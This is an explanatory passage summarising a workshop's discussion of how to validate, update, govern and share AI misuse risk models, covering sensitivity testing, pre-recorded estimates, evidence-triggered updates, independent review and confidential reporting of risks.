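Misuse models are hard to validate because they are meant to help prevent the disasters that would test them, whereas insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues report no agreed solution from the workshop, but describe several partial ones.

Modellers can test how sensitive a result is to each input. If doubling a doubtful figure barely changes the total, an error in that figure matters little. They can also check whether the same factors remain the most important when different experts supply the estimates. A stable ranking shows that the model is consistent, but it could still be wrong. Better data on a single factor would leave much of the uncertainty in the totals from SaferAI's models, because all four main factors contributed similarly to it.

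Experiments can test individual parts of a model. Before a trial like RAND's, modellers could write down how much they expect AI to help novices and then compare that estimate with the result. They would need to write it down beforehand because they cannot test an estimate against a result they used to set it. A match would support the estimate only for the AI systems and skills in the trial.

Participants wanted modellers to record every important assumption, with the evidence for it and how confident they are in it. Modellers can then see which figures are affected when new information arrives. That information could come from threat reports, incident databases and developers' usage logs.

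The workshop reached no consensus on how often to update a risk model, but participants generally preferred updating when the evidence changes to relying only on a fixed timetable. A much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack campaign or a surprising test result could each trigger an update. By that standard, SaferAI's risk models needed an update as soon as AI systems came close to the maximum score on Cybench. However, modellers who keep replacing their predictions can never be shown to be wrong. Keeping every dated version would let others check the old predictions.

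Some participants thought AI developers should produce at least the basic risk models, with outside evaluators free to challenge or extend them. They did not want the same organisation to help a developer build a risk model and later audit it. They also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together results from independent research groups. But that panel works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower risk estimates. AI companies would have similar reasons to prefer lower estimates.

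Outsiders need details to check a model, but some details could help attackers. Participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving trusted technical bodies access to the sensitive scenarios and figures. They suggested that a model's structure may often be more useful to others than its exact numbers, and safer to share. Publishing the structure without the numbers would let the public question what a model leaves out, but only the trusted bodies could rerun the calculation.

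Companies may also keep quiet about a risk they have found if disclosing it before a fix is ready could lead to lawsuits. Participants proposed legal protection for disclosures made in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of how a trusted third party could collect reports about AI. That system was set up because companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to their regulator.
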